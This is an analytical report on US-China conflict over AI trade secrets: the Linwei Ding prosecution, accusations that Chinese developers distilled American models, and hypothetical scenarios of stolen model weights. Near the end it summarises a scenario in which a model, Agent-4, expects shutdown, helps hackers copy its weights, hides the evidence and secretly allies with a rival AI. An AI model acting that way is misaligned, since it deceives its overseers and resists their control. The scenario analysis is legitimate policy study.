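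While still at Google, Ding founded a company called Zhisuan in Shanghai. In November 2023 he presented it to investors in Beijing at an event run by MiraclePlus, a Chinese firm that funds and trains start-ups (The Wire China, 2026). In December, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. Google found out and told the FBI within days. Agents broke down his door on 6 January 2024.

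Prosecutors charged Ding that March with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they expanded the case to 14 counts, one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of secrets. The jury convicted him of all 14 on 29 January 2026. Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026) described the verdict in its headline as most people would have understood it.

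### Why the espionage charges failed

Economic espionage under American law is trade secret theft by someone who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government, a body that government controls, or its agents. The foreign government does not have to order the theft or even know about it. Judge Vince Chhabria had rejected Ding's argument to the contrary before the trial. Prosecutors therefore had to prove what Ding intended or knew, but not that China had directed him.

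Prosecutors had some evidence. Ding had emphasized China's AI policies in presentations to investors, and in applying to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government he had promised to help China build internationally competitive computing power. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* also refers to his plans to work with two entities under Chinese state control. His lawyers replied that he had never used the files or given them to anyone. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that one of them told the jury Ding had spent months apparently planning things he never carried out.

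The dates were the main problem. The government said Ding had finished uploading the files in April 2023, but the best evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September to December. Chhabria did not see how a jury could infer from this later conduct what Ding had intended when he uploaded the files. The December download would have matched the timing of the evidence better, but prosecutors had not presented it to the jury as a separate theft.

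On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts and upheld the seven for theft. He found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. At most, he wrote, Ding had by late 2023 "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The lawyers Adams and Brown note in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026) that incompetence can help a defendant, since a muddled plan is poor evidence of a purpose.

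The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that a commercial recipient in China is not the same as the Chinese government. Many American officials would reply that the difference means little in practice, because a 2017 Chinese law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services. If Zhisuan had succeeded, the state could have demanded its technology. A security agency can reasonably worry about that, but it does not show what Ding intended when he pasted documents into his notes.

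The defence asked for three months of home confinement and argued that Google had suffered no actual loss. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervision, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The maximum was ten years in prison on each count. By October both sides had appealed, the Justice Department to restore the espionage convictions and Ding to overturn the rest.

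### Sanctions on the investors

On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus under a January 2023 law. The law covers any foreign person who has knowingly engaged in or benefited from a significant theft of American trade secrets, or given significant support to one, if the theft poses a significant threat to America's security, foreign policy or economy. The government first used the law in February 2026, and *The Trump Administration Targets Trade Secret Theft*, a client note from the law firm Steptoe, says nobody yet knows how serious a "significant threat" has to be.

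The sanctions did not contradict the acquittal, because the law behind them does not require a foreign government's involvement. They are harder to reconcile with the judge's description of the theft as feeble. MiraclePlus is on the list because it gave Zhisuan early funding in return for a stake, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) points out that this does not show MiraclePlus took anything from Google. Americans may no longer invest in any of the five entities or buy significant amounts of their debt. Those limits could harm an investment firm much more than one person's year in prison would harm a state.

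ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said the next day that the country's progress in AI had "nothing to do with" stolen secrets and promised "necessary measures", without naming any. On 21 October it repeated the complaint while objecting to a separate American order telling civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the same statement urged Washington to make good use of the two countries' new dialogue on AI. Beijing evidently did not think five small sanctions justified a rupture in relations, but the effect of Ding's case is hard to isolate because Washington was also threatening sanctions over distillation by then.

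### Three standards of proof

A criminal court decides whether one person committed one defined crime, and a jury must be sure of every element beyond reasonable doubt. The defendant can see and challenge the evidence. An acquittal therefore means that the government failed to prove at least one element, which might be as specific as a state of mind in April 2023, and it leaves open whether the government's wider suspicion is true. Winning against a foreign state is harder still. Feith explains in *The First “State Sponsor of Mass IP Theft”* that American law does not hold a foreign government responsible for thefts by others on its behalf, and that China's government is immune from most lawsuits anyway.

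Intelligence analysts, unlike courts, usually ask what a rival has and how it probably got it. They can use intercepted calls, informants and other material that no court would hear, and they don't have to name a culprit. American guidelines define "likely" as a probability of between 55% and 80%. The April 1999 assessment made no claim about Lee, so it could be right about Chinese espionage even though the case against him collapsed.

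Sanctions require less proof than a conviction. *50 USC 1709*, the U.S. law used against MiraclePlus, applies to anyone "the President determines" meets its conditions. Officials need no jury and may rely on classified evidence. A sanctioned company can sue, but American judges generally defer to the government in these cases and ask mainly whether it had a reasonable basis for its decision.

There are good reasons for the differences. A government that is 70% sure spies have reached a laboratory should tighten security there, but it should not imprison anyone. Problems arise when officials act on the weaker standard but describe their conclusions as if they had met the stronger one. The intelligence agencies wrote "probably" in April 1999, and a month later the Cox Report presented theft on a huge scale as fact. A Voice of America report on the 2026 sanctions, carried by China Money Network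 (2026), still said that a jury had convicted Ding of spying for China, and left out the acquittal two months earlier.

A failed prosecution can also mislead people into thinking that nothing was stolen. After Parker's apology, many Americans concluded that the whole Los Alamos affair had been invented, although US intelligence agencies still believed that China had obtained secret warhead information.

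The accused government often knows the truth, and in Ding's case what China learned is bad for the United States either way. If Chinese agencies had nothing to do with him, Beijing saw Washington blame it for one man's business plan, and it may reasonably conclude that holding back its real spies would earn it no credit. If they were involved, the acquittal taught them that a thief who works through a start-up and keeps no written orders is hard to connect to the state.

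### Scientists under suspicion

Both cases also affected people whom nobody had accused. After Lee's arrest, Asian American academic groups urged scientists to boycott jobs at the weapons laboratories. In April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought Ding's case if it had involved another country, Law360 reported. He let the case proceed and later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury.

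The best data come from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. MIT Technology Review identified 77 cases in December 2021. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted by then. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge of economic espionage or trade secret theft. Many of the others were against academics accused of leaving Chinese jobs or grants off official forms. Prosecutors dropped one of the best-known cases, against the MIT engineer Gang Chen, a year after his arrest. When the department ended the programme, Matthew Olsen, its head of national security, said he had found no evidence of bias but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of it.

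Yu Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. About 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars helped distribute the survey, which may have attracted people with grievances, and hostility towards Asians during the pandemic must explain some of the fear. But the same team also counted more than 1,400 scientists who switched from American to Chinese institutions in 2021, 22% more than the year before.

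Departures like these can transfer more knowledge than a spy could. Qian Xuesen, who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 because officials suspected he was a communist. The United States held him for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the development of its missiles. American AI companies face the same risk, because their top researchers carry much of the practical know-how that is hardest to steal. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, estimated that in 2022 about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States.

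The threat is still real. In 2021 an American jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal jet engine technology from GE Aviation, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. American agents had lured him to Belgium, and his messages and files tied him to the ministry, which is the kind of evidence that Ding's prosecutors lacked. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* concerns Chenguang Gong, an engineer who stole designs for sensors that detect nuclear missile launches.

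Ding's case is a good argument for monitoring how employees handle documents. He copied documents from Google's network for about a year before anyone stopped him, and prosecutors said that a colleague had scanned his badge at the office to make it look as if he were there while he was in China. Google could have caught him much earlier by watching for employees who moved hundreds of documents to private accounts. That check works on a thief of any nationality, including one who steals only for himself.

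## The dispute over distillation, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026 there was a larger dispute than Ding's case, which concerned one engineer's files. It was over distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. American companies and officials accused China's best-known AI developers of doing this on an enormous scale and called it theft. Over 20 months the accusations became more specific and more official, and two of them came within weeks of a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. They are therefore the best evidence so far of how a public accusation of AI theft affects relations between the two countries.

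### DeepSeek in 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released R1, a model that could compete with leading American models and had apparently cost far less to train. American technology shares fell sharply. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*).

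How DeepSeek had nearly caught up with American developers mattered for American policy, because the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 to keep its lead. If DeepSeek had done it through its own ingenuity, the restrictions were not working very well. If it had copied American models, the lead was safer than it looked, because a developer that depends on copying will usually stay somewhat behind.

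DeepSeek's researchers disputed the accusation in September 2025, when Nature published their paper on R1. They told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages they trained on would have contained some AI-written text. OpenAI said it had seen signs of distillation but did not publish data that outsiders could check.

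### The companies publish figures

Anthropic published the first detailed evidence on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it.

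| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | How Anthropic traced them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive replies | Request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, using tools and computers | Request data that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using tools | Infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

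Anthropic became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of near-identical requests for careful data analysis, any one of which would have looked innocent alone. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which gives a student model more to imitate than the answer alone. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting Claude's responses. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

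DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. That may not be trivial, since DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples when it distilled R1 into smaller models of its own. But Anthropic could see only the requests, not what the developers did with the answers or how much worse their models would have been without them. It also had an interest in the matter as a competitor and a supporter of chip export controls, and it used the disclosure to argue that the controls were working better than China's progress suggested.

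In a letter to a House committee the same month, OpenAI described "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" through new and better-hidden methods (Defense One, 2026). Fortune (2026) pointed out that the line between theft and standard industry practice was unclear. Anthropic said that the developers had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions, which is closer to alleging a breach of contract than a crime.

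### The April memo and the Beijing summit

The US government adopted the complaint on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He named no companies. He promised that the government would share intelligence with American developers, help them build defences and explore ways to hold the offenders accountable. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* called the offenders "China-backed actors", which went further than the memo, since a company can be based in China without government backing.

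On 24 April the State Department sent a cable to its posts around the world. Satter reports in *US issues global warning over allegations China is stealing intellectual property* that the cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and told diplomats to warn other governments about the risks of using distilled models. The department had sent a separate message for delivery to Beijing. The formal complaint therefore seems to have followed the public accusation, leaving China little chance to respond privately first.

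China's embassy in Washington called the allegations baseless and said Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the United States was smearing the achievements of China's AI industry and should promote scientific exchange instead.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee wanted stronger action, and on 22 April it had unanimously approved a bill that would require the government to publish a list of companies caught extracting American models and allow the President to freeze their assets. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends leaving the sanctions to the President's discretion, arguing that a penalty he can delay or withdraw gives him something to bargain with. It also concedes that the debate had so far relied on disclosures by the affected companies, and that the public record did not show how central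 distillation was to any particular Chinese developer.

The memo came three weeks before Trump was due to meet Xi in Beijing, as The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* noted. The visit, the first by an American president since 2017, went ahead in mid-May. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, neither government's account of the meetings explicitly mentioned their competition over technology. Washington had even approved the sale of some Nvidia chips to Chinese AI firms, but DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* says Beijing held up the deal.

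A month later it emerged that the United States had also held back from putting DeepSeek on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. The department usually refuses the licence. According to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026), a republished Reuters report, a committee of several departments had approved the listing of DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but the Commerce Department had not published DeepSeek's listing. The department had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in over a decade. People familiar with the matter said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, feared provoking Beijing.

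Tom's Hardware linked the delay to Trump's visit in particular. The visit may have been one reason, but the delay began in late 2025, soon after the two countries agreed a trade truce, and continued after Trump returned. Washington also had other complaints against DeepSeek. In 2025 a senior State Department official said that the company supported China's military and intelligence services and had tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Since Washington had not listed DeepSeek over those allegations, it was unlikely to do so for distilling Claude.

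### The accusation against Moonshot

In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that was good at coding and cheaper than its American competitors. On 22 July Kratsios said the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build it. AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026) reports that he also accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for distilling American models and switching between methods of access to avoid detection. He said the company had also acquired servers with advanced Nvidia chips and used such servers in Thailand, probably for training.

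Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then wrote that when Chinese firms' distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". He was the first senior official to publicly threaten specific penalties over distillation. The Commerce Department was also investigating whether Moonshot and others had obtained American chips illegally.

Moonshot told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. This claim and Kratsios's could both be true, because a developer can train a model with a new architecture on another model's answers. Moonshot's claim is easier to verify than Kratsios's, since the company usually publishes its models' weights.

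The accusation divided Americans. CTV News reported that Chinese models accounted for about 60% of American companies' use on OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models. A ban would therefore have hurt many American businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied against the cheaper Chinese models. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, suggested that the administration could "create large amounts of regulatory risk" around using them. Sacks, who had accused DeepSeek of distillation a year and a half earlier, now said that the leading American laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their competition and that the "Kimi Panic needs to stop".

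People at OpenAI also took different positions. Its co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilling its systems, and called distillation "definitely a technical issue", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. The same article describes a compromise the administration was seeking, which would treat authorized or small-scale distillation as a normal part of AI development and covert distillation on an industrial scale as theft. This allowed it to criticize Moonshot while still supporting openly published models. But nobody said how many exchanges count as industrial. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had told O'Brien that finding unauthorized distillation among legitimate requests would be like looking for needles in an enormous haystack.

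### "AI hegemonism"

China's fullest reply came on 27 July, when its commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" and said that the allegations had no basis in fact or law. The ministry threatened "all necessary measures" against any action that did China substantive harm. *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gives the supporting arguments.

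One of them was that Chinese models had come out at around the same time as the leading American ones, and were ahead in some fields. The timing is weaker evidence than the ministry suggested, because if MiniMax could start extracting answers from a new Claude model within a day, a developer could finish training its own model on them soon afterwards. Being ahead in some fields is better evidence of original work, but a company can do original research and also distil other companies' models.

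The ministry also alleged a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. American companies do use Chinese models. For example, Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the coding tool Cursor, had acknowledged basing its latest product on a Moonshot model. But Moonshot had published that model for others to build on, whereas Anthropic had barred Chinese companies from using Claude, and the resellers' customers gained access by deception. The charge is stronger as a complaint that American companies apply their principles inconsistently, since they had trained their own models on books and websites without the owners' consent.

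China had a reasonable legal case, because no court had resolved the doubts Lohn raised in April about whether distillation is illegal. The ministry could also cite support from nearly 200 American start-ups, which had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

The statement ended by calling for more dialogue on AI. On the same day the ministry issued another statement objecting to a new American tariff of 12.5%, so AI was only one of several disputes it was handling. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted the campaign as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially with open models.

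### The September advisory

On 8 September, 16 days before Xi was due at the White House, the NSA, the FBI and CISA published their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They described distillation as "the critical core" of the companies' work and called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the data.

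The most diplomatically serious claim was that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies said this in both the advisory's summary and its passage on attribution, but did not explain in either place how they knew. China's government almost certainly knew of the practice, since American officials had been complaining about it for 20 months. But awareness is much less than the direction or control that would make the state legally responsible.

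Parts of the advisory are also careless. It says that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Those it names include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and long after R1 was public. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they did not say so. The models they accuse Moonshot of using include one that OpenAI had published for anyone to download. These mistakes do not refute the main accusation, which agrees with what several companies had reported separately, but they make the document easier to dismiss, especially because the agencies kept their evidence secret.

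One of the agencies' recommendations resembles the American response to the Farewell dossier. They advised companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the stolen answers would be worth less. The United States kept its tampering secret in 1982, whereas the three agencies announced this tactic in a public document. The announcement may deter some distillers, but honest customers also learn from it that they might get worse answers if a company wrongly suspects them.

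China's response was milder than in July. The foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears" and said two major AI powers should cooperate more, according to Newsday's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The embassy was harsher, calling the American focus on distillation a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, as Egypt Independent's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* (2026) reported. Neither the ministry nor the embassy announced retaliation.

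### Did the quarrel wreck the AI talks?

In July, Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, warned in a report carried by CTV News that Chinese retaliation could "scuttle" both a planned dialogue on AI and the leaders' meeting on 24 September.

Xi still came to Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session by November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that the announcement did not explain what kinds of incident would justify using the channel, so it is unclear whether a suspected theft of model weights would qualify.

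The leaders also extended their trade truce by two months and agreed to work on crisis communication between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes Trump as remarkably warm towards Xi, though the summit produced no major breakthroughs. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the difficult questions the leaders left unresolved.

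The accusation and the negotiation interfered little with each other, and Bessent took part in both. In July he threatened Chinese AI companies with sanctions. On the day of the advisory he told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". Less than two weeks later he met Chinese officials to arrange the incident channel.

Still, the summit did not prove the July warnings wrong. Triolo had said that the danger depended on how many companies Washington punished and how severely, and before the summit Washington punished none of them for distillation. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that Washington had still not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for this reason. The summit therefore showed that the talks could survive a detailed public accusation, but not that they could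 survive serious penalties. The talks may even have depended on this restraint, since the officials who delayed the listings were trying to avoid a rupture.

The outcome also differs from that of 2015, when a threat of sanctions shortly before a visit by Xi helped to produce a promise not to steal trade secrets. In 2026 a similar threat before a similar visit produced no announced promise about distillation. China probably found the threat less convincing this time, because Washington had delayed approved listings for a year. China could also threaten more in return. It had restricted exports of rare earths, the metals that American carmakers, chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, and the White House was still asking for normal supplies at the September summit. Xi would also have found it harder to promise not to distil than not to steal trade secrets, because most AI developers distil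 something and Beijing maintained that the technique was legitimate.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and discussed AI. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while China's account said that AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. The commitments were vague, but the leaders were still discussing AI ten weeks after the advisory and after further American measures against Chinese AI companies.

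### The restrictions that came anyway

Both countries tightened their rules that autumn. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public through papers or open releases would be exempt. Until the final list took effect, companies had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

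In July Beijing had reportedly considered cutting off overseas users as retaliation. The October draft would do much less. It exempted the programming interfaces through which distillation usually happens, so it would not stop an American company from distilling a Chinese model. American start-ups would also keep their access to Chinese open models. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft looks more like a tool for later use than a punishment for the advisory, although the summer's threats may have encouraged Beijing to prepare it.

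American measures followed within days, including the sanctions on Ding's start-up and its investors and the order telling civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. Anthropic had meanwhile made distillation harder without waiting for the government. Zhou describes a change in October that stopped customers from editing the record of a conversation, which distillers had done to draw out Claude's reasoning.

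The most consequential measure was the Commerce Department's rule of 19 November to restrict Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, which threatened the computing power they used abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually released a major model every six months and expected that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* attributes the developers' trouble to both the rule and the American companies' own crackdown, so nobody can yet say how much each contributed. Moonshot's estimate describes the worst case, and the company had an interest in making the rule sound damaging.

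The rule was at most partly a response to distillation. American officials had long known about the gap in their controls and would have had good reason to close it even without distillation. Early in 2025 the Commerce Department said it would replace a Biden-era regulation on the worldwide trade in AI chips. It then stopped enforcing that regulation without publishing a replacement, which may have let Chinese companies obtain chips outside China. The allegation that DeepSeek had used shell companies in Southeast Asia also dates from 2025.

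The distillation dispute probably made it easier to act, because in July Kratsios had accused Moonshot of both copying an American model and training with American chips in Thailand. Anthropic had argued in February that the two problems were connected, since large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. On that view, fewer chips should mean less distillation.

There is some evidence for the opposite effect. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), published two days before the rule, describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The review found that Chinese organizations were using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to make up for their shortage of chips. A developer with too few chips to discover a technique by trial and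 error has more reason to copy the results. A chip shortage may therefore increase the temptation to distil while also reducing how much a developer can do with the output.

Most earlier evidence came from American companies and officials, but the documents in the review came from China, and many of their authors had published them openly. This supports the American claim that the practice was widespread, and suggests that many of the people involved did not regard it as theft.

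### Why stolen weights would be different

Distillation was already expected by the time Washington complained formally. Sacks had accused DeepSeek in January 2025, so the April memo and the September advisory confirmed what most officials already believed. Neither government learned much about the other's intentions. By contrast, the unexpected discovery of a stolen weights file could quickly change an official's opinion of China.

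The law would also be clearer if a model's weights were stolen. Distillers mostly paid for the answers they collected, but they used false names and broke the seller's rules, and lawyers disagree about what offence that is. Breaking into a company's network to copy its model is a crime in almost every country. Beijing could still deny the theft, but it could not defend it as common industry practice.

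The theft of model weights would be harder to blame on companies than distillation was. The American agencies alleged only that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, and Washington could direct its threats at Moonshot while its negotiators dealt with Beijing. If hackers broke through a leading developer's defences and took the weights, investigators would first suspect an intelligence service, and Washington would then be accusing the government it was negotiating with.

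A distiller also gets less than someone who steals the weights. The State Department's cable said that distilled models match the originals on selected tests but "do not replicate the full performance". American and British government testers found in July that K3's cyber capabilities were well below those of other frontier models, although its coding had alarmed Washington. Distillers also need continued access to the model, so the victim can defend itself by closing accounts, checking identities or changing what the model reveals, none of which works against someone who already has the weights.

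An accusation of distillation can also reassure the accuser. It let Bessent say that China could never get ahead, and let Anthropic say that China's rapid progress did not mean the chip controls had failed. A president who believes that China is only copying can complain and keep negotiating. But the theft of the best American model's weights would suggest that the United States had lost some or all of its lead, and officials who had been willing to postpone penalties for the sake of a summit might decide that they could no longer wait.

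## Scenarios and proposals for stolen frontier weights

No theft of a leading model's weights has become public, so the only detailed accounts of how governments would react to one are hypothetical. The best known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario that drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. *AI 2027* warns that its forecasts are much less certain after 2026, and Kokotajlo and colleagues have since moved them later. Its account of a theft is still useful because few other writers have described what each government would do next.

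### The theft of Agent-2

In the scenario, the leading American developer is a fictional company, OpenBrain. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026, mainly because China has only 12% of the world's computing power for AI. Chinese spies already steal OpenBrain's research secrets routinely. They expect only one chance to steal the weights, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and tighten its security. China's leaders can steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one that may be harder to steal.

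China waits until February 2027 to steal OpenBrain's model weights. By then OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the speed of its research on algorithms, and has shown it to the US government. Officials are most interested in its ability to find software flaws. With help from an insider, Chinese hackers copy the weights in under two hours. An AI system that monitors OpenBrain's network traffic detects an unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House.

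The President adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little damage, because China has moved 40% of its AI computing power to a single site and cut it off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan to show they are serious, and DeepCent hurries to get Agent-2 running.

By August DeepCent is two months behind, down from six, and advancing at half of OpenBrain's pace. Research is now so fast that those two months represent at least 20 months of ordinary progress in algorithms. The White House asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres. Hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of American AI chips. China also has an interest in an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats fail.

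### Which steps the scenario argues for

| Step | Assumption behind it | Does *AI 2027* argue for it? |
|---|---|---|
| China copies the weights | The company cannot keep out a determined state | Yes, in detail |
| The company notices at once | Its monitoring works during the theft | No, and a technical note says the thieves fool or disable live monitoring |
| Washington blames China | Signs of a state operation point to one particular state | No, although Russia is trying to steal the same model |
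| The government tightens its hold | Officials already see the model as a military asset | Yes |
| The President orders cyberattacks | Sabotage is a better response than a protest or sanctions | No |
| The cyberattacks fail | China has isolated its main site | Yes |
| Both sides signal around Taiwan | A quarrel over a stolen file becomes a military one | Only in part, by explaining why Taiwan's chips matter |
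| The copy does not close the gap | A thief without enough chips gains less | Yes, with estimates |

The scenario gives reasons for most of the technical steps but few for the political ones, which matter most for relations between the two countries. The President goes from discovery to sabotage without a protest, a public accusation or a threat of sanctions. When Fuchs gave away the design of an atomic bomb, the United States responded mainly by suspending talks with Britain and speeding up its own weapons programme. That precedent weakens one way the scenario could be defended, which is that a model that triples the speed of research is a bigger loss than turbine designs or personnel files and so calls for a stronger response.

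Attribution is probably the weakest step. *AI 2027* calls the signs of a state-level operation "unmistakable", but skill and resources only show that some state was involved. An American president would want better evidence before attacking Chinese computers, and might have to wait weeks for it.

### The same theft without retaliation

AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with a second scenario that includes the same theft, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In this one, OpenBrain has two American competitors that are only a month behind. After China steals Agent-2, the White House puts military and intelligence staff into all three companies. The companies accept this but keep racing, because any that slowed down would lose to the other two.

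This time there are no cyberattacks on DeepCent and no military movements around Taiwan. The scenario does not explain the difference, though it says the US government reacts somewhat more competently overall than in *AI 2027*. It is also much shorter, so the retaliation may have been cut for space. Still, almost the same theft leads to a military confrontation in one scenario and to better security in the other, which suggests that even its inventors do not think the confrontation is inevitable.

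The second scenario also contains a theft that nobody discovers. In October 2027 OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, has developed goals of its own and expects the company to shut it down. It uses its role in OpenBrain's security to let Chinese hackers copy its weights and to hide the evidence. Later that month the US government begins to seriously consider a joint pause in AI development with China, which it might never have done had it known about the theft.

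Keeping the theft secret protects relations for only a few weeks. In November American intelligence learns that DeepCent suddenly has a far better model, without learning why, and the President uses emergency powers to transfer most of OpenBrain's computing power to a competitor. A victim can therefore start racing harder in response to the stolen model's abilities without ever learning of the theft. The theft also goes badly for China's leaders, because Agent-4 secretly allies itself with DeepCent's own AI, so what they stole works against them.

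### Deterrence by mutual sabotage

In *AI 2027* sabotage is a punishment for theft, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats it as a way to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI.

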